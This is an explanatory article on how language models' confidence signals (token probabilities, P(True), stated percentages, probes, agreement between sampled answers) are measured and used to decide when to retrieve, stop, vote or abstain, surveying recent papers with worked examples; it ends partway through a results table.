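# How language models use their own confidence to retrieve, stop, check and refuse

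## What it means for confidence to control generation

Confidence-based control means estimating how likely a language model's output is to be right and using that estimate to choose what the system does next. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its false answers read as fluently as its true ones, so tone is a poor guide to which to trust. But the computation behind an answer can be measured, and the measurements tend to differ between right and wrong answers. Most research has focused on how to make these measurements well. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent shift from scoring an answer after it is complete to using confidence to change the answer while the model is still writing it.

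### How a model writes, and what it leaves to measure

A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far as input and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.15 to "Sydney", and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens.

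Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce "Canberra" on four runs and "Sydney" on the fifth. The program divides the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the draws more varied, and a lower one makes them more alike.

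The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36, which is a log-probability of about −1.02. Entropy describes the full distribution at a step, including the tokens the program did not pick. It is minus the sum of p log p over all tokens, so it is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Both quantities describe the model's predictions about which text comes next, and they are evidence about truth only where tests show that high-probability answers are right more often.

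A language model computes its output through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers with access to the hidden states can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is their working before the final answer. A trace is ordinary generated text, so all of these measurements are available at every point in it. Retrieval means fetching documents from a database or the web and adding them to the text that the model continues.

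A confidence signal is any score, read from the model or stated by it, used to indicate how likely an output is to be right. It can be a token probability, a probe's output, the share of repeated answers that agree, or a percentage the model gives when a user asks how sure it is.

### Having the information and acting on it

The most important distinction here, between monitoring and control, comes from psychological research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides the mind into an object-level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level. Control is the flow down, which starts, continues or ends an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells the speaker nothing about the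 other end, so a system that only controls still needs a separate source of information, and they therefore call the two logically independent.

Monitoring and control can exist without each other. Nelson and Narens illustrate monitoring without control with a spy, or a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. They also describe the reverse, a mechanism that acts without feedback, like a heater on a timer that comes on at six whatever the temperature. Language models can show either pattern. A model's token probabilities may drop sharply on the questions it gets wrong, and it may still give those answers. Another model may attach the same apology to everything it writes.

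Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, looked for these patterns in 20 models by asking each model, after every answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than right ones. Cacioli considers keeping nearly every answer consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model with no information about its errors would also keep everything.

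A test can tell those apart only if it measures the information separately from the choice. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark built to do this, found that models could identify their stronger and weaker subjects, but giving them this information did not reduce their failures when they had to choose an action. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, identify this as the case of monitoring without control.

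Monitoring and control together are usually called metacognition, but *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of the term. Many papers use it for any prompt that asks a model to reflect and revise. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sensibly applies the same three questions to every finding: what does the system monitor, how do researchers know, and does the result change any later step? For a well-measured confidence score, the first two questions can have clear answers while the answer to the third is no.

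### The loop

People use the simplest complete control loop whenever they answer from memory. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) proposes a model in which a person retrieves a best candidate answer, judges the probability that it is right, and volunteers it only if that probability clears a criterion. The criterion depends on the stakes, so a witness under oath should set it higher than someone playing a parlour game. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two stages to language models. In its account, a model first forms a confidence estimate, then applies a threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain.

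Answering and withholding are only two of the possible actions. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Confidence as Control*, a 2026 survey, write the loop in a form that covers the rest:

state ξ → score κ → transformed score T(κ) → policy δ → action a → new state F(ξ, a)

Suppose a system is halfway through an answer about a recent court ruling. The state ξ consists of the question, the draft so far and the remaining computing budget. The score κ applies to some unit of the work, perhaps the sentence the model has just written, and might be the lowest token probability in that sentence, say 0.22. The optional transformation T could be a correction fitted on old answers, in which sentences scoring 0.22 were right 40% of the time, so it converts 0.22 to an estimate of 40%. The policy δ is the rule applied to the result, for instance "search if the estimate is below 60%", where 60% is the threshold.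 The action a is therefore a search. F adds the retrieved passage to the text, and the loop begins again from this new state, in which the model's probabilities for the rewritten sentence will also be different.

Li and colleagues do not require κ to be a probability. It can be a vote share or a second model's verdict, provided it affects a later decision. They acknowledge that these signals are not interchangeable. A value of 0.7 has a different meaning as the fraction of ten sampled answers that agree than as a token probability, so there is no reason to expect a threshold tuned for vote shares to work for token probabilities.

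The policy may be part of the model's learned behaviour, or part of what van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, the ordinary code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. An engineer can read and change a threshold in the harness, but has to infer a threshold inside the model from what the model does.

A low confidence score can lead a system to retrieve evidence, sample another answer, revise its current one, or decline to answer. A high score can lead it to stop reasoning early, which saves computation. Each of these actions can also fail. A search may return a misleading page, further samples may outvote a correct first answer, and revision may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Stopping early may end the reasoning just before the model would have found its mistake, and the system may decline a question it could have answered correctly.

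### Four measures and one example

The signal can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

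Confidence can easily be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. A model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. No threshold can filter out its errors without also removing its right answers, because they all have the same confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith give the opposite case, a person who assigns 0.41 to every right answer and 0.40 to every wrong one. These probabilities are badly calibrated, but a threshold set between them removes every error.

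Choosing which answers to hold back therefore depends on discrimination, which recalibration usually cannot improve. The common method, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) applies to its scores, stretches and shifts the scale without changing the order of the answers. Calibration gives the threshold a meaning. The paper scores a right answer at 1 − τ, a wrong one at −τ and an abstention at zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ on average, which simplifies to p − τ. The system should answer exactly when p exceeds τ, but it can apply that rule only if its confidence is a calibrated estimate of p.

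The other two measures describe the whole system's behavior. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it instead answers only the 60 questions on which its confidence exceeds a threshold, it gets 54 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
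| No threshold | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| With threshold | 54 | 6 | 40 | 60% | 10% |

The threshold reduces wrong answers from 30 to 6 by withholding 40 answers, of which 24 would have been wrong and 16 right. Withholding 40 at random would on average have left 18 errors and a risk of 30%. Using the threshold is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds (16/24) as much harm as a right answer does good. Under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues with τ at 0.85, a mistake loses nearly six times as many points as a right answer gains, and the model scores −15 over the hundred questions without the threshold and +3 with it. A user who checks everything anyway may be better served by the model without the threshold, which gives 70 right answers.

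Raising the threshold further tends to lose more correct answers for each gain in accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith describe earlier experiments of theirs in which people who could skip questions became 19 percentage points more accurate, while the share of items they got right fell by only about 3 points. A much harsher penalty for mistakes raised accuracy by another 15 points but lowered the share of items answered correctly by 13. When Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence had no relation to correctness, a higher threshold reduced the number of right answers without improving accuracy.

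A system can often lower its risk just by answering fewer questions, so a low risk figure is hard to interpret without the coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the threshold until two methods answer the same share of questions, then compares their risk. A better signal can improve both risk and coverage. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Terven and colleagues replaced a model's own calibrated judgement of its answers with a scorer trained for the purpose. Across two thresholds combined, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The trained scorer also did better than the model's own judgement on a second set of questions, but it scored below zero under their scoring rule, and never answering would have scored zero.

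In the example of 100 questions, the threshold withheld 24 wrong answers and 16 right ones, but it corrected none. Retrieval and revision can raise the number of right answers above 70, which a threshold on answering cannot do, but they can also introduce errors that the accuracy figure doesn't show. If a round of revision corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the total is still 70. Evaluating any such loop therefore requires checking whether it removed errors or replaced them with new ones.

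## Confidence signals read from a single answer

A program can score a finished answer in four ways without having the model answer the question again. It can read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, have the model judge the answer true or false, ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or apply a probe to the model's hidden states.

| Signal | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
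|---|---|---|
| Log-probability or entropy | Token probabilities (for entropy, the whole distribution) | None |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the next token | One more pass over question and answer |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Probe | Hidden states, plus labelled answers to train on | Almost none after training |

What a program can access often determines which confidence signal it uses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, so a program that receives only text usually has to prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating.

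### Token probabilities

For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_L to a question q, the two standard scores are:

summed log-probability = Σ log p(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

length-normalised log-probability = summed log-probability / L

The sum of token log-probabilities falls with every added token, so it favours short answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, slightly below the 0.36 of three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, even though the shorter answer contains the least certain tokens. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives 0.90 for the long answer and 0.71 for the short one. But averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with the first five words near probability 1 and "Sydney" at 0.30, the average is 0.82.

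Entropy takes the rejected alternatives into account. Suppose a model gives its top choice of four options a probability of 0.7. The other 0.3 may all go to one other option, for an entropy of 0.61, or be spread evenly over three, for an entropy of 0.94. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, converts entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by the maximum, log K for K options, and subtracting the result from one. The first case then scores 0.56 and the second 0.32.

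These scores depend on wording as well as fact. A model that reliably identifies the first US president still divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so a right answer may score low. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues avoided this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by listing the possible answers under letters and reading the probability of each letter. In that format, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the model less accurate and less well calibrated. It was apparently better at comparing the listed options than at judging whether any of them was right.

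There is some evidence that the gap between two answers' logits measures evidence about the question, not just a preference for one reply. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models simple images and asked, for instance, which of two patches had the higher contrast. Identical images produce identical logits, so they made many images at each level of difficulty and varied irrelevant details such as position. Among equally difficult images, the model Qwen 2.5 7B was right more often when the gap was larger. In the contrast task, the gap alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for difficulty alone.

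The gap also followed the pattern expected of an observer with noisy evidence when the model made errors. Such an observer gets an easy image wrong only when noise pushes the evidence just past the dividing line, so it should have low confidence in those errors. The model also had low confidence in its errors on easy images. On complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness but no longer showed this pattern, so the best support for reading logits as evidence comes from tasks much simpler than most questions people ask.

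### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). The program shows the model a question and a proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the probability of "(A)". However long the answer is, the judgement takes one token, so paraphrases no longer split the probability. Phalod's version pools the spelling variants of each word and computes

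P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where each ℓ is the pooled logit for that word.

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Models also judged their own answers less accurately than options written by people, perhaps because a model tends to produce only answers that it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped on short-answer questions.

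P(True) requires an extra pass and the log-probability does not, so P(True) is worth using only if it better separates right answers from wrong ones. Phalod compared the two signals on five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each model chose an option by average log-probability and then judged its own choice. The tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for three of the models.

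| Test | Model | Average log-probability | Summed log-probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

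On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers best for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. If Qwen-7B may get at most 10% of its answers wrong, it can answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using the sum and under 1% using the average. Under the same limit on TruthfulQA, it can answer 0.3% of the questions using P(True) and 12% using the sum. P(True)'s ranking score on TruthfulQA was 0.363 for TinyLlama, the smallest model, so its wrong answers tended to get higher P(True) scores than its right ones.

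Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. The summed score sometimes picks different answers, so it may have fewer errors only because its answers were better to begin with. This is probably why Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge has a higher AUROC with P(True) but slightly more errors in the most confident half of its answers (26.8% against 25.3%). Also, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B got only 28% of ARC-Challenge right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little knowledge for any signal to detect.

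Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood. That would fit the results, since a model that has learned a misconception will probably use it both to answer and to check the answer. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that this difference explains the results. The wording of the check also affects how well it works. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, asking the model to audit its answer raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.548 to 0.620. The average log-probability, which needs no extra pass, scored 0.611, so P(True) beat it only with the audit prompt.

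### Asking for a percentage

A model can state its confidence in the same generation as its answer, which, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, avoids most of the cost. If the logits are available, a program can also look behind the printed number. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the softmax to the number tokens alone:

qᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), for i and j from 0 to 100

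where fᵢ is the logit of the number i. A printed "90" could then turn out to be a near tie between 90 and 60.

Stated percentages usually have the problem that they hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, have a similar problem. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

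Larger models can do better. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 7,227 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and its log-probability had one of 0.76. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for log-probability.

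The rankings are so similar that the stated number might just be the log-probability put into words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* tests this on the same model. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. Each position in a language model can draw only on earlier text, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request. If that state already holds a confidence estimate, changing the state should change the rating.

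Kumaran and colleagues copied the hidden state at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. This lowered the confidence rating, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. In a shorter version of the prompt, they also blocked attention from the position that produces the rating to certain earlier positions. Blocking attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant position.

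So when asked for its confidence, the model mostly reads an assessment that it stored just after the answer, rather than working one out at that point. The assessment also contains information that the log-probability does not. The activations at the line break explained 38.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on log-probability together explained 10.0%. Altering the position that generates the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues found similar storage in two other models, one of them a reasoning model, and describe it as the dominant route without claiming that it is the only one. Despite this extra information, the stated confidence ranked answers slightly less well than the log-probability in these experiments, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

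### Reading the hidden states directly

In its simplest form, a probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h:

score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b using questions whose outcome is known. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. When they grouped questions into bins, the probe's scores on Qwen2.5-7B correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Their prompts never mentioned confidence, so the model's ordinary processing of a question contains this information.

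A probe can also work before the model writes anything, which helps in deciding whether to search first. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their model that estimates, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer correctly. They called this output P(IK), for "I know", and trained it together with the rest of the model. After training on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853. A probe therefore needs testing on the kind of question it will be used for.

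### Why the signals disagree

The signals can disagree about the same answer because they respond to different things. A right answer with several natural phrasings may have a low log-probability and a high P(True). A model may output "95%" because it usually does, while a probe on its hidden states predicts that the answer is wrong. Miao and Ungar looked for this second conflict in three models by comparing the direction in the hidden states that best predicts accuracy with the direction that best predicts stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. That alone is weak evidence that the signals are separate, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and scores read along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

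In one comparison of prompts, when a model only rated its chances of solving a problem, without solving it, the difference between its high- and low-confidence states pointed partly the same way as the difference between its high- and low-accuracy states (a cosine of up to 0.26). When it solved the problem and rated itself in one generation, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two differences pointed in partly opposite directions. Asking for the rating in a separate call takes more compute, but on this evidence it may be worth it.

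### What a threshold needs from a score

Recalibrating the scores with a function g that keeps them in the same order does not change which answers the system releases, provided the threshold t is also changed to g(t), because a score s is above t exactly when g(s) is above g(t).

P(IK) trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were badly off. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training data lowered it to 0.042. Because the ranking was already good, a few labelled arithmetic problems would have been enough to find a useful new threshold.

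A threshold fixed in advance needs calibrated scores. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback gave probabilities that were much too extreme, and that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them. For a choice between two options, that correction turns 0.95 into 0.76. A rule to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.85 would therefore wrongly release this answer if it used the raw score. The equivalent threshold for raw scores is 0.987.

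Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of answers by confidence only when every question has two options. For example, a two-option question might have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while a four-option question has 0.60 on the favourite and the rest spread evenly. The four-option question's favourite scores higher at first, but a temperature of 2.5 reduces its score to 0.38 and the other favourite's to 0.52. In such cases, recalibration can change which answers the system withholds, even with a new threshold.

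### Wrong answers given with high certainty

A confidence threshold cannot stop a wrong answer whose confidence is above it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for hallucinations (false statements by a model) that were confident wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly. They kept only questions that a model got right six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, then asked them again after an introduction. One version of the introduction described a child who wanted help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate typos, described two students who only needed to pass a test.

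To separate certain from uncertain answers they chose the threshold T that minimises

(wrong answers scoring above T) + (right answers scoring below T)

on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. An obvious objection is that a story about students who need only a pass mark, typos included, invites poor answers.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with more ordinary wording. For the main measurement they used 56 prompts, such as an instruction to answer clearly and accurately, and had people check that the prompts were neutral. They tested versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models answered about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one-third of those from Natural Questions correctly in all six attempts. Across all the prompt styles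 in the study, they then got 3% to 14% of these known questions wrong.

Certainty was high in 9% to 43% of the wrong answers to known questions, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. These percentages exclude right answers and errors on questions that the model had failed before. On Natural Questions, Mistral got about 9% of known questions wrong, and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors were roughly 4% of known questions. Some of these errors also counted as certain under the other two measures: the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning.

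These errors were too consistent to be just the few wrong answers that any imperfect signal scores highly by chance. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under two groups of prompts overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. There is also some evidence that the models had the knowledge. Shifting the hidden states towards those typical of right answers corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

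A control loop that searches or abstains only when confidence is low will do neither when the model is wrong with high certainty. A stricter threshold catches more of these errors, but it also withholds right answers, many of which had low certainty in both studies. A probe on the hidden states helps somewhat. In *HACK*, the probe did only slightly worse on high-certainty errors than on errors in general, while methods based on certainty did much worse. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in the probe's training data to 65% helped it catch more of them, but it still missed many.

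A system can also check some answers regardless of confidence, for example by looking up every drug dose. Or it can rephrase the question, since the models in these experiments had answered all of these questions correctly when asked plainly. If two wordings produce different answers, the system has found a conflict that the first answer's confidence score did not show. It still has to work out which answer to trust, and if the model has learned something false, it may make the same mistake however the question is worded.

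## Agreement between repeated answers

A program that sees only a model's text can still estimate the model's certainty by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, self-consistency, as a way to improve accuracy. The program samples several reasoning traces, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each, and returns the answer a that maximises

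votes(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if trace i ends in a and 0 otherwise. The winner's share of the votes then serves as a confidence signal. If 32 of 40 traces end in "18", the program returns 18 with a vote share of 0.8.

With 40 traces per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. UL2-20B, a much smaller model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that different correct lines of thought lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to reach the same answer as each other.

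### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Now suppose the samples share all their errors. On 60% of questions all five are right, and on the other 40% all five give the same wrong answer. Each sample is still right 60% of the time, and so is the majority, so voting doesn't improve accuracy. The vote share also can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is 1.0 for both.

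Voting can lower accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong, even when the samples are independent. If each sample is right with probability 0.4 and there are only two possible answers, a vote of five samples is right 32% of the time. But if the wrong answers all differ from one another, two right samples are enough to win, and the vote is right at least 66% of the time. The value of voting therefore depends heavily on how much the wrong answers vary.

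### Comparing meanings instead of strings

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. For answers in sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) first groups the samples by meaning. The method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if a language model or a smaller classifier judges that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups instead of over tokens. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples. The standard version uses the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, and performs about equally well.

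A model asked ten times for Australia's capital might answer "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. The entropy is 1.28 if each wording counts as a separate answer, but it falls to 0.33 if answers with the same meaning are grouped, because nine of the ten then agree. If the four wordings had named four different cities, grouping by meaning would have left the entropy at 1.28.

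Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a probe. Its grouping of answers by meaning sometimes fails. For a question about when a television service launched, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so compatible correct answers looked uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

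Long passages contain many claims, so one score for the whole text is of little use. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. In one version, the program samples 20 more passages from the same prompt and asks a model whether each passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If the model answers "No" for 13 passages and "Yes" for the other 7, the sentence scores 0.65.

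Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style articles written by GPT-3. Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, and SelfCheckGPT identified these sentences better than GPT-3's token probabilities did. The method takes a lot of computation, since an average article of eight sentences needs 20 extra passages and 160 checks. A sentence also scores worse if it includes a true detail that the other passages leave out. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim into questions and sampling new answers, so that every sample addresses the same point.

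### Stopping when the vote is settled

If the first several samples agree, drawing another 30 is usually unnecessary. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) therefore checks after each sample whether the most common answer is likely to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the rule. Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and let θ be the leading answer's true share. With a uniform prior, the posterior for θ is Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1), and sampling stops once the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 passes a threshold.

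With a threshold of 0.95, Adaptive-Consistency continues sampling after three agreeing samples (0.938) but stops after four (0.969). If one sample differs, the leading answer needs six votes (0.965). The method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed budget, and up to 7.9 times fewer. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* adds a second way to stop early. It alternates between solutions written in words and solutions written as programs, and treats agreement between the two formats as strong evidence for the answer.

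The rule estimates whether more samples would change the majority answer, not whether that answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated stopping at consensus, using stored samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Stopping at consensus reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8, but the majority answer was wrong 60.3% of the time either way.

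### Giving confident traces more weight

In a plain vote, a muddled trace counts as much as a careful one. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, propose a weighted vote called CISC. The model scores each of its own traces, and trace i, with confidence cᵢ, gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. The temperature T sets how much confidence matters relative to the number of votes. Suppose three traces give answer A with confidence 0.6 and two give B with confidence 0.9. A wins with 53% of the weight at T = 1, but B wins with 55% at T = 0.5.

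Taubenfeld and colleagues tested CISC on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning questions. With P(True) as the confidence score, CISC with ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6, a reduction of 46%. With five samples, the reduction was 41%. At equal numbers of samples, CISC's accuracy was only 1.1% to 1.6% higher in relative terms. The reductions are much larger than the accuracy gains because a plain vote improves so slowly after the first few samples that it needs many more to match a small gain.

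The best-calibrated score was the least useful for weighting. When the model rated each trace as 0 or 1, its recalibrated scores had the smallest calibration error of the four methods, but the saving with ten samples was only 10%. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and also ranks answers well across questions. But all the traces for any one question get the same weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as the plain vote.

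A confidence score used to weight repeated answers has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, P(True) was higher for the right one 62.3% of the time, and the stated confidence percentage was higher for it 56.1% of the time.

Later evidence is less favourable. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, with eight samples per question, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time and was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. Althoubi's tests had between 83 and 500 problems, while most in the CISC study had about 5,000. An improvement of 1% is about one problem in 90, so Althoubi's results make a large gain unlikely but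 don't rule out one as small as CISC's.

### Cutting off weak traces

A system can also discard low-confidence traces altogether, and it saves the most if it can do so before they are finished. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, do this with a method called DeepConf. At each token they compute

C = −(1/k) Σ log p, summed over the k most probable tokens

This is high when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69.

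DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest window. For each question, it first generates 16 complete traces and uses their scores to set a threshold. DeepConf-low, the aggressive version, sets the threshold so that only the top 10% of those traces would pass. It then abandons any new trace as soon as its window average falls below the threshold, since later tokens cannot raise the trace's lowest score. DeepConf takes a confidence-weighted vote among the surviving traces and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight or it has started 512 traces.

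The table compares DeepConf-low with a plain vote over 512 traces on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Test | Plain vote | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
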